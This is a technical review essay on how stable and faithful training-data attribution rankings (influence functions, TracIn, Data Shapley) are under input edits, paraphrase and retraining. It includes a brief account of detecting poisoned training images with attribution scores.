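*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) used training examples as test inputs, either unchanged or with one small random edit, and checked whether the original example came first in the ranking. The original should come first because no other training example is nearly as similar to the test input.

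They used BERT classifiers trained on 6,920 SST sentences and 10,000 MNLI pairs, and computed influence for the last layer only. Each edit added a random token at a random place, removed a random token, or replaced a random token with another from the vocabulary. For MNLI, they edited both the premise and the hypothesis. The table gives the percentage of training examples that came first in their own ranking.

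| Method | Data | Unedited | Added | Removed | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (Euclidean) | SST | 100 | 99.9 | 66.5 | 99.9 |
| Relative influence | SST | 95.8 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 95.8 |
| Plain influence | SST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Nearest neighbour (Euclidean) | MNLI | 100 | 100 | 36.7 | 100 |
| Relative influence | MNLI | 92.5 | 92.5 | 32.6 | 92.5 |
| Plain influence | MNLI | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

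Even when the test input is unedited, plain influence functions recover only 0.01% of SST sentences in first place, or one out of 6,920. They recover 0.34%, or about 24 sentences, in the top ten. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that a few training examples with very large gradients rank highest for *any* test input.

A deletion test on these rankings would probably show an overlap near 100%. The recovery test reveals the problem immediately, without retraining.

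It is unclear how much this affects the original deletion test, which also used plain influence functions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that rankings from BERT's top five layers correlate highly with rankings from the last layer alone, so including more layers may not help much. But Han and colleagues got at least some relevant examples, such as one about a *tedious norwegian offering* for a review containing *tedious*, so their rankings evidently depended on the input to some degree.

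Relative influence should find an unedited example every time, because the cosine of a vector with itself is 1. It misses 4% on SST, possibly because the code measures the test loss against the *predicted* label. If so, any training sentence that the model misclassifies would get a test gradient pointing the opposite way from its training gradient, and would drop to the bottom of the ranking. This would fit with nearest-neighbour search, which ignores labels, recovering 100%. It would also explain why the original is in the top ten hardly more often than it is in first place (96.0%).

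The odd result is that removing a token does so much more than the other two edits. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not explain it, and the obvious explanations don't work:

- Removal takes away evidence, but so does replacement.
- Removal shifts the position of later words, but so does adding a token.
- The parameter gradient could be unusually sensitive to removal, but nearest-neighbour search doesn't use gradients and drops just as far.

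There is some reason to suspect the other two columns instead. On MNLI, the results for adding and replacing tokens match the unedited ones to the last printed digit for all eight methods in the paper, both for first place and for the top ten. Putting a random word in both sentences of 10,000 pairs should change at least a few rankings. Perhaps many of these edits never reached the model, for instance by landing in the padding that fills short inputs up to a fixed length. This is a guess, but someone could check it using the code Pezeshkpour and colleagues released.

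If the removal figures are right, they suggest that deleting a single random token can change the influence ranking a lot. The original example starts with a large lead over all others, so it should be among the last to lose its place. Yet after a deletion, relative influence put it outside the top ten for 28% of SST sentences. That is within the range of the original test, where deleting a token from a film review replaced between 16% and 35% of the top ten on average, depending on the token's saliency, but those examples had no such lead. The method of removal may explain some of this. Han and colleagues hid the token from attention, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues presumably cut it out, which Hase and colleagues found to be more disruptive.

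The drop is larger on MNLI partly because each pair has two deletions. Of the SST examples that relative influence recovered without edits, 68% still ranked first after one deletion. If two deletions acted independently, 46% would still rank first after both. On MNLI, only 35% did, so sentence pairs still seem somewhat more fragile than single sentences, as they did in the original test.

### Reversing the meaning

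A ranking *should* change when the meaning of the input does. Han and colleagues tested this on the HANS pairs whose premise entails the hypothesis. They negated each hypothesis by hand, so that *The lawyers saw the professor* became *The lawyers did not see the professor*, and the correct answer changed to "non-entailment". Then they looked at the kinds of training examples that were influential rather than at the individual examples.

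They considered two shortcuts that an inference model might learn from MNLI. One is that shared words suggest entailment, and the other is that negation suggests non-entailment. If the model uses a shortcut for a given input, the training pairs with the strongest influence should tend to show it, whether they support the prediction or oppose it. To measure this, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's influence score $z$ against a property $y$, such as the share of words that its premise and hypothesis have in common, and fitted a curve:

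$$y = a z^2 + b z + c .$$

A positive $a$ gives a U shape: the property is more common at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. A negative $a$ means the property is more common among pairs with little influence. If the property is irrelevant, $a$ should be about zero.

| Average $a$, in thousandths | Shared words | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original hypotheses | +3.05 | −1.13 |
| Negated hypotheses | +0.53 | +0.27 |

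These coefficients are small because they multiply squared influence scores. A training pair ten standard deviations from the mean has $z^2=100$. Leaving the linear term aside, the curve for the original hypotheses puts such a pair's share of common words about 0.3 higher than an average pair's. With the negated hypotheses, the difference is 0.05, close to the result for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, whose average coefficient was 0.65 thousandths. Negation, which had been typical of unimportant training pairs, became slightly more common among the influential ones. Han and colleagues conclude that the model recognised the new cue and that the two shortcuts compete.

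If the label flips and every influence score simply changes sign, the overlap rate could fall to zero, but $z^2$ stays the same and so does the coefficient $a$. Han and colleagues do not mention this useful property. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change $a$ either, because the scores are normalised. The drop from 3.05 to 0.53 must therefore mean that the gradient turned towards different kinds of training examples.

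This is a good reason to compare the properties of the top examples as well as the examples themselves. Suppose a deletion replaces all ten top examples, but nine in each list are pairs whose hypothesis copies a phrase from the premise. The overlap rate is zero, yet a reader would draw the same lesson from both lists. If the new list instead consisted of pairs containing *not* or *never*, the overlap rate would still be zero, but the explanation would have changed.

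The evidence from this experiment is fairly weak, though. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, so the averages probably cover about 15 pairs, and the paper gives no error bars. It also doesn't report how often the model changed its prediction.

The edit also reduces the word overlap with the premise. All five words of *The lawyers saw the professor* occur in the premise, but only four of the seven words in the negated version do. Training pairs with many shared words might lose influence because of this lower overlap, not the change in meaning. A sensible control would be *The lawyers did see the professor*, which adds new words without a negation.

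Pezeshkpour and colleagues got a weaker result for shared words on HANS pairs that their model wrongly labelled as entailment. In the ten most influential training pairs, the average share of common words was 0.44 for plain influence functions, barely above the 0.40 for random pairs, and 0.56 for relative influence. Their model was less accurate than Han and colleagues' (71.2% on MNLI compared with 84.6%), and they considered only the top of the ranking, not both ends. But the comparison suggests that the properties found depend heavily on the attribution method.

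Even when a pattern is clear, Sindlinger and colleagues warn, a training example may score highly because of some other feature that tends to occur with the one being studied. For example, training pairs with many shared words might also have short hypotheses. Experiments in which the relevant training data is known can rule this out more convincingly.

### Rewording

A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so ideally it would also keep most of the explanation. Two experiments tested this by rewording a training text, using the reworded version as the test input, and checking where the original text ranked.

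Both used In-Run Data Shapley, which calculates scores while the model trains. Its simplest form is an idealised version of TracIn that adds up gradient dot products at every training step instead of at a few saved checkpoints. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) introduced the method and tried it on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, ranking about 320,000 training passages. For the test, GPT-4 rewrote three source passages to four different degrees.

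*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on the smaller DistilGPT-2, with single sentences from Wikipedia and about 1,000 candidates. It adapts the scores to Adam, the kind of optimiser used to train most language models. Adam scales each parameter's step according to its past gradients, whereas the earlier scores assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

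The table shows the average rank of the source text, where 1 is best. BM25 is a standard search-engine formula that only matches words.

| Version of the source | BM25 (2024) | Influence (2024) | BM25 (2026) | Influence (2026) | In-Run, SGD (2026) | In-Run, Adam (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 140.8 | 166.4 | 3.4 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 151.8 | 150.0 | 6.6 |
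| Heavy paraphrase | 1.6 | 39.3 | 169.8 | 152.6 | 192.6 | 96.6 |
| Similar topic | 20,917.3 | 292 | 328.4 | 150.4 | 233.0 | 69.4 |

In the 2024 experiment, In-Run Data Shapley did slightly better than influence functions, with average ranks of 1, 1, 32.3 and 145.6. These ranks are good for a list of 320,000, but the paraphrases were not very demanding. Even the heavy paraphrase of a passage about the Malaysian band OAG kept the names of the musicians and their academy, so plain word matching still ranked the source near the top.

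The "similar topic" version is a different text, about a classical violinist who tries jazz. There is no particular reason to expect the source passage to rank first for it, so it is hard to say whether an average rank of 292 is a success or a failure. With only three passages, a single bad rank could also account for most of that average.

Ding and colleagues made the test harder by rejecting, for the last two versions, any rewrite that reused names, identifiers or long content words from the source. Their Adam-based scores worked well after light rewording, but after a heavy paraphrase the source ranked 97th out of 1,000 on average. A user who looks at the top ten would usually not see it.

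Influence functions ranked the source at about 150 whether the test input was almost the same sentence or only on the same topic. A ranking that hardly depends on the input could produce this pattern, as in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' recovery test. Chance would give a rank of about 500, so the ranking may have some connection to the source. But every average in Ding and colleagues' table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each is the mean of five ranks. The standard error of the mean of five random ranks is about 130, so the improvement from 96.6 to 69.4 in the last column is probably noise.

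The two experiments contradict each other on light paraphrases. Influence functions and SGD-based scores ranked the source first in 2024 but around 150th in 2026, even though the 2026 list was less than a hundredth as long. Ding and colleagues attribute the poor result to the mismatch between SGD-based scores and a model trained with Adam. This can't fully explain the difference, because the 2024 model was trained with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, and its scores also assumed SGD. Text length may matter more, since a paragraph full of names gives a more distinctive gradient than one sentence. Yu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with attribution benchmarks in general. The benchmarks change the training data, test inputs and task all at once, so nobody can tell which one causes a disagreement.

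Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested a larger model, a version of OLMo with 1.2 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 988 prompts and answers from the model's fine-tuning data. They then used cosine similarity to compare each paraphrase's gradient with the gradients of the original and the four other training examples with the most similar wording.

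When both the prompt and the answer were paraphrases, the original ranked first 99.3% of the time. Some of the few failures came from paraphrasing errors. When given a request to translate a German sentence, the paraphraser returned the translation instead of rewording the request.

When the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, the original ranked first only 21.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 20%, and with 988 prompts the difference is within the margin of error. Using only some of the model's weights raised the rate slightly, to an average of 25.6% for the best type of component.

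The answers probably explain most of this contrast. Their median length is 369 tokens, compared with 21 for the prompts, so a new answer replaces nearly all of the text that determines the gradient. Hinterleitner and colleagues treat finding the original training example as a minimum requirement for a reliable influence ranking. That is reasonable for a close paraphrase, but less so for a new answer, which that example may have influenced very little. Only retraining without the example could show whether it had a real influence that the ranking missed. Testing with new answers is also closer to how people would use attribution on a language model, because they usually want to explain text that the model wrote.

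None of these paraphrase experiments measured an overlap rate. They tracked one training text already known to be relevant, so the other nine examples in the top ten could have changed completely without affecting the results. A simple way to measure overlap is to rank the training data for a text and for its paraphrase, then count the top-ranked examples they share. Repeating this with one word deleted from the same texts would show whether deleting a word changes the ranking more than rewriting the whole sentence does.

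## How much does the ranking change when the input does not?

A ranking can change even when the test input does not, because someone estimates the scores again on the same model, retrains the model, or changes the training data. An overlap of 65% after a deletion is a large change if the ranking for the unedited review would otherwise stay the same, but unremarkable if a rerun would replace a third of the list anyway.

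These changes affect different parts of the influence score $\nabla_\theta L_{\hat y}^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$. Deleting a token changes only the test gradient on the left. A new estimate changes only the error in computing the true score. Retraining changes the parameters $\hat\theta$, and with them the test gradient, the Hessian and every training gradient. New training data does the same, and also changes which examples can be ranked.

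### Estimating the scores again

Han and colleagues used one trained model per task for the whole deletion test, so differences between training runs can't have affected their overlap rates. The only noise comes from LiSSA's estimation error, and much of that cancels because the code resets the random seed before each computation. The 65.2% overlap for film reviews therefore mostly reflects the deletion, though it was measured on only one model.

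Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the estimation error on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. Their networks were small enough that they could invert the Hessian exactly. Scores from the random recursion matched retraining almost as well as exact scores did, although the gap grew as they added layers. This result is encouraging, but it does not show how much two LiSSA runs would differ on BERT.

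Damping can change the ranking even without sampling noise. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, also inverted the Hessian exactly, and found that small changes in the damping term $\lambda$ changed the scores a lot. This can happen because a direction with curvature $\mu$ gets the weight $1/(\mu+\lambda)$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.002 cuts the weight from 909 to 476 in a nearly flat direction with $\mu=0.0001$, but hardly changes it in a direction with $\mu=1$. Two people who analyse the same model with different default damping could therefore get different lists.

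### Training the model again

K and Søgaard trained small convolutional networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and handwritten As from Bs. The digit task used 1,000 training images from MNIST, and the letter task used about 800 from a similar dataset, CoMNIST. Accuracy was between 95% and 100%. They trained four versions of each network that differed only in their random starting weights, scored the influence of every training image on each of 200 test images, and compared the versions in pairs. They then repeated the experiment, varying the order of the training data or the batch size instead of the starting weights.

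For digits, the table gives the percentage of the top 10% of training images that two versions share. By chance, they would share 10%. The last two columns come from a second experiment that varied starting weights and data order together.

| Method | New starting weights | New data order | New batch size | Both weights and order | Averages of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 18.8 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 17.5 | 25.8 |
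| Influence functions | 26.1 | 32.8 | 29.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| TracIn, every step | 55.3 | 19.0 | – | 21.9 | 18.6 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 55.8 | 78.6 | 75.3 | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| Representer points | 62.5 | 84.1 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 93.5 |
| Gradient dot product | 59.1 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 57.8 | 87.3 |
| Gradient cosine | 55.4 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 62.2 | 89.4 |

When influence functions rank the training images, two networks with different starting weights share only 26 of their top 100. Leave-one-out retraining is even less stable, with an overlap of 19% for digits and 12% for letters. Removing an image alters every later training step, so the new network may end up slightly better or worse on the test image by luck. A poor approximation can't explain the low overlap, because leave-one-out retraining measures the effect directly.

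For influence functions, the top-10% overlap between two versions is well above chance, which is surprising because their rank correlation is only 0.01. This may be because the same images get large scores each time but with different signs, so an image that supports the prediction in one network often opposes it in the next. If the same 200 images always had the largest absolute scores and each sign were random, two versions would share about half of their top 100 while the correlation stayed near zero.

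The rank correlations for the last four methods are much higher, at 0.66 to 0.91 with new starting weights, but much of this may come from the labels. Suppose there are two equally common labels, every training image with the predicted label ranks above every image with the other label, and the order within each label is random. Two such rankings have a correlation of 0.75, but their top-10% overlap is 20%. The overlaps of 55% to 62% are therefore better evidence than the correlations that these methods agree about individual images.

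TracIn depends heavily on data order when it measures the change in test loss at every step. An image that comes up early, while the loss is still falling fast, gets more credit than a similar image that comes up later. Using a few checkpoints instead avoids most of this dependence.

K and Søgaard recommend averaging each score over many trained models. When they compared the averages from two separate sets of 20 models, the overlap rose to between 82% and 93% for the last four methods in the table, but did not rise for influence functions.

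A standard formula for averaging independent measurements helps to explain the difference. If the scores from two single models have correlation $r$, averages over $M$ models should have correlation

$$r_M=\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)r}.$$

For representer points, $r$ is 0.896. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.994 when averaging over 20 models, and the experiment gave 0.995. For influence functions, $r$ is 0.008, so reaching a correlation of 0.8 would take about 500 models. It may take even more, because the formula predicts 0.14 for 20 models and the experiment gave 0.005. A few models with nearly singular Hessians could produce very large scores and dominate the average. For BERT, averaging over 20 models would take more than three hours per test input at the original speed of ten minutes per ranking, plus the time to train the models.

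A stable method may not be useful, so K and Søgaard tested the methods on poisoned data. They added a small visual trigger to 100 training images of one of two characters, relabelled them as the other, and checked whether these images had high influence on test images with the same trigger. For digits, all seven averaged methods identified the poisoned images. For letters, only gradient cosine and the two versions of TracIn did. Representer points failed on letters even though the overlap between their averages was 83%. Influence functions succeeded on digits despite an overlap of 29%, so scores that rank single images erratically can still separate a large group of influential images from the rest.

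### What the scores estimate in each model

Two models can rank the training examples differently without either ranking being wrong. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions in neural networks estimate a local effect, so the scores depend on which trained model is used. Suppose one sentiment model relies on *tedious* to classify a review and another, trained with a different seed, relies on *sometimes*. Different training examples should then be influential in the two models, even if both predict the same label.

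Leave-one-out retraining has a different problem, because the effect of one example is usually small compared with the variation between runs. In the hypothetical case from the first section, removing *a deeply moving portrait* raises the loss on the test review by about 0.005. If the loss on this review varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting the effect takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. (This assumes independent runs and requires the effect to be twice its standard error.)

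In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat an influence score as a random variable with a mean and a variance over training runs. They trained small image classifiers ten times with each training image and ten times without it, saved the last five checkpoints of each run, and tested whether the average effect differed from zero. They kept the datasets small (150 training images of three digits, and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10) so that they could test every pair of a training and a test image.

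| Average p-value | Digits, new starting weights | Digits, new batches | Photographs, new starting weights | Photographs, new batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.331 | 0.025 | 0.692 | 0.487 |
| Influence functions | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.575 | 0.484 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.363 | 0.000 | 0.587 | 0.517 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.236 |

A high p-value means noise between runs could easily explain the effect. Changing the batches adds less noise than changing the starting weights, and the harder dataset is noisier under both. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that one should trust attribution only for pairs whose average effect is much larger than its variation across runs. Such pairs are rare, but the researchers found some in several experiments.

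The p-values are better for comparing conditions than for judging any one of them. A well-calibrated test should give an average p-value of 0.5 on pure noise, so 0.692 is suspiciously high. This is probably because the average effect is measured between models with the same starting weights, while the variance also includes pairs with different starting weights, which would make the test overstate the noise.

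Nguyen and colleagues also consider holding the original model fixed, since people usually want to explain a specific model. The score would still vary, because retraining without the example can produce many different models. An influence function avoids this ambiguity by estimating the effect close to the existing parameters, but it no longer predicts what full retraining would do.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, not just its mean and variance, depends on the dataset. Some training examples change that distribution drastically without changing its mean. For example, a review could make half of all training runs more confident in a prediction and the other half equally less confident. Averaging its scores would give zero and hide the effect.

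Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through each training step. This derivation does not require a convex loss, so it gives influence functions a better theoretical basis in deep networks than the original derivation, but it does not make the scores for a single run more stable.

### Are larger networks less stable?

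Basu and colleagues argued that influence functions become unreliable as networks grow. They measured the rank correlation between influence scores and the actual change in loss after removing an example and briefly retraining from the existing parameters. This correlation shows how accurate the scores are for one model, but not whether two models give the same ranking.

On Iris, widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, made a bigger difference. A small network trained with it had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.51 without it. Weight decay adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, much as damping does. But unlike damping, it is part of the training loss, so retraining includes the same penalty, and the scores and the retrained model are based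 on the same objective.

For larger image classifiers, the table gives the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss, using the 40 most influential training images.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
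| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Accuracy mostly falls with size. Weight decay does not always improve it, and for VGG13 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the scores were more accurate without it. Each number comes from one test image, but for the small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

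Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for that layer, whereas Basu and colleagues seem to have used the whole network on Iris. Leaving out the hidden layers could reduce the effect of depth, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

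For larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues also found poor agreement with retraining, but they suspect that the retraining test may be as much at fault as the scores. During retraining, the loss on a test example settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. They also show two cases with a rank correlation of about 0.85, one where the estimated and actual changes in loss match closely apart from scale, and another where they differ widely. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) summarises this later work as showing that some reported failures can depend on how researchers evaluate the scores.

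The Basu et al. experiment on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, supports the suspicion about retraining. The correlations between influence scores and measured changes in loss were below 0.15, but when Basu et al. trained the network for two more epochs on *all* the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing one photograph is unlikely to have an effect anywhere near that size. A low correlation here is weak evidence about the influence scores, because the measured changes are mostly noise.

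### Changing the training data

An example's influence also depends on what else is in the training set. Suppose a model learns from two nearly identical reviews that *tedious* is negative. Removing either review changes little because the other remains, though removing both could change the prediction. Leave-one-out retraining would therefore give each review a score near zero, and adding a third copy would lower the scores further.

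*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies how often an example's score has the wrong sign when the rest of the training set is redrawn. It shows that, for an example that is helpful on average, the probability of a negative score is at most the variance of the score divided by the square of its mean. This bound is useful only if the score's standard deviation is smaller than its mean. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, for example, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

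Wang and colleagues recommend the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding an example to training subsets of every size. One example matters more in a small subset, so its average effect is larger and the sign should flip less often. Their proof assumes that an example's effect shrinks as the dataset grows and that the variance is highest for the full dataset. It also compares upper bounds rather than actual probabilities, though their experiments agree with its conclusion. The sign matters less for the deletion test, because a ranking can change completely among examples that all have positive scores.

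Instead of resampling the data, Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate how much the scores could change in the worst case. They use TRAK scores for ResNet-18, training only its last layer on CIFAR-10. For each score $\tau$, they compute an interval

$$\tau\pm\epsilon L ,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how far the training distribution may move and $L$ is a bound on how fast the score can change as it moves. If the intervals of two scores do not overlap, their order is certain for every change within the limit.

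With ordinary Euclidean distance, this certifies 0% of pairs. The bound is too loose to guarantee that any pair keeps its order, though some or even all of them may. TRAK multiplies by the inverse of a feature covariance matrix whose eigenvalues span five orders of magnitude, so a small movement in a direction where the training data barely varies could change the score enormously. The bound must cover such changes, which makes $L$ about 77 million.

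Li and colleagues then measure distance relative to how much the data varies in each direction. Movements that TRAK magnifies now count as long, so $L$ falls to about 1 million and the method certifies 68.7% of pairs. The TRAK scores are the same in both calculations, so the rankings have not become more stable. With the new distance, the bound no longer has to cover some of the changes that the Euclidean bound did.

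The bound is weaker for test inputs unlike the training data, which fits the suspicion that HANS pairs have less stable rankings than film reviews do. For the most unusual inputs, the algorithm caps the term that widens the interval. This makes the interval narrower than the theory requires, so the guarantee may not hold for those inputs. The guarantee also assumes the network's features are fixed and doesn't cover retraining that ends at a different minimum.

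Yu and colleagues fine-tune a language model on invented facts and vary what else is in the training data, for instance by adding documents that resemble a question but do not answer it. Because they know which documents state each fact, they can tell whether a change in the ranking makes it better or worse.

### Ranking groups instead of examples

If two training runs learn the same pattern from different examples, the ranking of individual examples may change while the ranking of patterns stays the same. The gain from grouping was modest for the small tabular model in *From Behavior to Provenance*, where the average rank correlation across seeds and checkpoints rose from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions. (The paper's introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86 without saying how these relate to the other figures.)

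A correlation of 0.85 is far higher than the 0.01 that K and Søgaard found for influence functions, but the experiments differ in ways that favour the tabular model. Its scores explain average performance on 22 datasets rather than a single prediction, so quirks of individual inputs partly cancel out. The comparisons also include different checkpoints, which may resemble each other more than models from separate training runs. And the correlation covers the whole ranking, so it could be high even if the top ten examples changed.

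### One model or a training procedure

The original deletion test can support a claim about the particular BERT models that Han and colleagues trained. Comparing the ranking after a deletion with the ranking from rerunning LiSSA with a different seed on the same model and input is enough to show that the deletion changed the ranking in that model. A broader claim, such as that BERT fine-tuned for inference is most sensitive to the loss of the most negative token, requires several trained models. Testing more sentence pairs on the same model doesn't help, because the results could still be peculiar to that training run.

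Retraining can also change which token has the highest saliency. If one model relies on *moving* and the next on *film*, deleting the most salient token removes a different word for each model. The test should therefore delete the same words for every model first, and then each model's own most salient token.

Results from small image classifiers suggest that retraining could change the ranking more than deleting a token does. For film reviews, deleting the most positive token left 65.2% of the top ten training examples and 72.0% of the top 100 in place. For handwritten digits, retraining from new starting weights left only 26% of the top 100 in place, even though chance overlap was ten times higher. Rankings from fine-tuned BERT models probably overlap more than those from the digit networks, because the BERT models share pretrained weights and only their output layer starts out random.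 The original code's heavy damping also moves the scores towards a gradient dot product, a measure for which the digit networks had 59 of their top 100 examples in common.

Measuring this for BERT is feasible. Five models, 80 test inputs and four rankings per input (one for the full input and one for each of three deleted tokens) require 1,600 rankings, which would take about 11 days on one graphics card at the original speed.

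## Does an unstable ranking mean an unreliable explanation?

Deleting a word from the test input changes the ranking of training examples, and retraining the model can change it even more. Neither fact shows that the explanations are wrong, because stability is different from faithfulness. Stability is how little a ranking changes when something else does. A ranking is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the prediction, so removing the top-ranked examples and retraining should change the output more than removing other examples does.

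A toy classifier illustrates the difference between an unstable ranking and an unreliable explanation. It scores each word by averaging the labels of the training reviews that contain it (+1 for positive, −1 for negative), then adds up the scores of the words in the input, ignoring *a*, *and* and *film*. Suppose *funny* occurs in four training reviews, three of them positive, which gives it a score of 0.5. *Moving* occurs in three other reviews, two of them positive, and scores 0.33. The test input *a funny and moving film* then scores 0.83, which is positive.

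This model is simple enough to calculate exactly how removing each training review changes the score. Removing a positive review that contains *moving* lowers the score by 0.33, and removing one that contains *funny* lowers it by 0.17, so the two positive *moving* reviews rank first. After *moving* is deleted from the test input, the score is 0.5 and the prediction is still positive, but the *moving* reviews no longer have any effect, and *funny* reviews take the top two places. The overlap rate for the top two is 0%, even though both rankings are exactly correct.

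### Four cases

A ranking should change if deleting tokens changes which training examples have the largest real effect on the output. There are four cases, depending on whether the ranking should change and whether it does.

| | Real effects changed | Real effects stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking changed | After deleting *moving*, reviews that contain *funny* replace reviews that contain *moving* | After deleting *a*, a review of a car-chase film replaces *a deeply moving portrait* |
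| Ranking stayed the same | After deleting *moving*, the same mislabelled review still ranks first | After deleting *a*, *a deeply moving portrait* still ranks first |

The deletion test shows whether the ranking changes, but not whether the training examples' actual influence on the prediction changes. Measuring that influence requires retraining the model without those examples, so people usually rely on their own reading of the text and assume that deleting *moving* matters and deleting *a* does not. But a model may respond to *a* in ways no reader would expect, so a change in the ranking that looks like an error could be correct.

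An explanation can still be unreliable when its ranking correctly changes or stays the same after tokens are deleted. A ranking can change when it should and still bring in the wrong examples, and a method that always returns the same list will look correct whenever the real effects stay the same.

### Should similar inputs get similar explanations?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that many tests of explanations assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this holds, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is unfaithful. The assumption also implies that dissimilar decisions should get dissimilar explanations, so a list of training examples that stays the same when the prediction flips would count against the method.

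Ghorbani and colleagues give a practical reason to want stable explanations. Suppose a classifier labels a tissue image malignant and the explanation highlights one region. A clinician might biopsy that region or look for the same feature in other patients. If a visually identical image gets the same diagnosis but a different highlighted region, the clinician doesn't know which region to rely on, even though both diagnoses are right.

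The argument applies only to similar inputs, and deleting a token doesn't always produce one. Deleting *moving* from *A funny and moving film* removes just one word, but it removes 40% of the toy classifier's evidence. Han and colleagues deliberately deleted the tokens with the most extreme saliency scores, which are the edits least likely to leave the model with a similar input. The argument is stronger for the median token. Deleting it replaced about two of the top ten training examples, a much smaller change than in the main results. But even some median tokens mattered, such as *athlete* in the pair about the athlete and the senator.

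In the main reply to their own worry, Ghorbani and colleagues argue that both explanations can be correct because the network itself responds differently to the two images. They therefore suggest changing the network or its inputs rather than the explanation method, for example by limiting how nonlinear the network is.

Stability can't be the same standard for every explanation, as even the simplest network shows. If the output is $w\cdot x$, the gradient with respect to the input is $w$, so a plain gradient saliency map is identical for every input. The gradient with respect to the parameters is $x$, so the influence ranking can change with every input. The model isn't fragile, and the explanations differ in stability because the two methods measure different things.

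The reply that an unstable ranking may accurately reflect a sensitive model works better for saliency than for influence. A gradient can be computed exactly, whereas an influence score is an estimate, and for BERT it depends on damping and a random recursion. The estimate could be wrong before the deletion, after it, or both times, so someone still has to check whether the instability comes from the model. Even an accurate explanation may not help the clinician much, because one that holds for only one exact image reveals little about the next patient.

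### Do saliency and influence really disagree?

Han and colleagues inferred that saliency maps and influential examples disagree on inference because deleting the most negative token changed the ranking most. That conclusion needs roughly these premises:

1. The sign of the saliency score is right, so deleting the most positive token lowers the model's confidence and deleting the most negative one does not.
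2. The ranking changes more when confidence falls more.
3. No other effect of the deletion changes the ranking much.
4. The 30 HANS pairs are typical of inference.

The link between confidence and ranking is the weakest premise, because a change in confidence alone leaves the training examples in the same order. Prediction flips and broken sentences can reorder them, but the published averages do not separate out these effects.

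It also matters which of the two sentences loses a word, because HANS hypotheses use only words from their premises. For example, the premise might be *The athlete by the doctors encouraged the senator* and the hypothesis *The athlete encouraged the senator*. If *senator* is hidden in the hypothesis, the four remaining words all still occur in the premise, but if it is hidden in the premise, one of the hypothesis's five words no longer has a match.

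Han and colleagues found that training pairs whose premise and hypothesis share many words are unusually influential for HANS inputs. Hiding a word in the premise could therefore change the ranking by reducing the number of shared words. If the most negative tokens came from premises more often than the most positive ones did, this alone might produce the surprising result. The paper does not report where the deleted tokens were.

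It is also possible that saliency failed and influence didn't. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, randomly moving each pixel up or down by 8 left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000, for all three saliency methods they tried. Influence rankings changed much less under slightly stronger random noise. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the networks and measures differ. The overall shape of the saliency maps also changed little, even where individual pixels did. But these results give no reason to treat saliency as the standard for judging influence.

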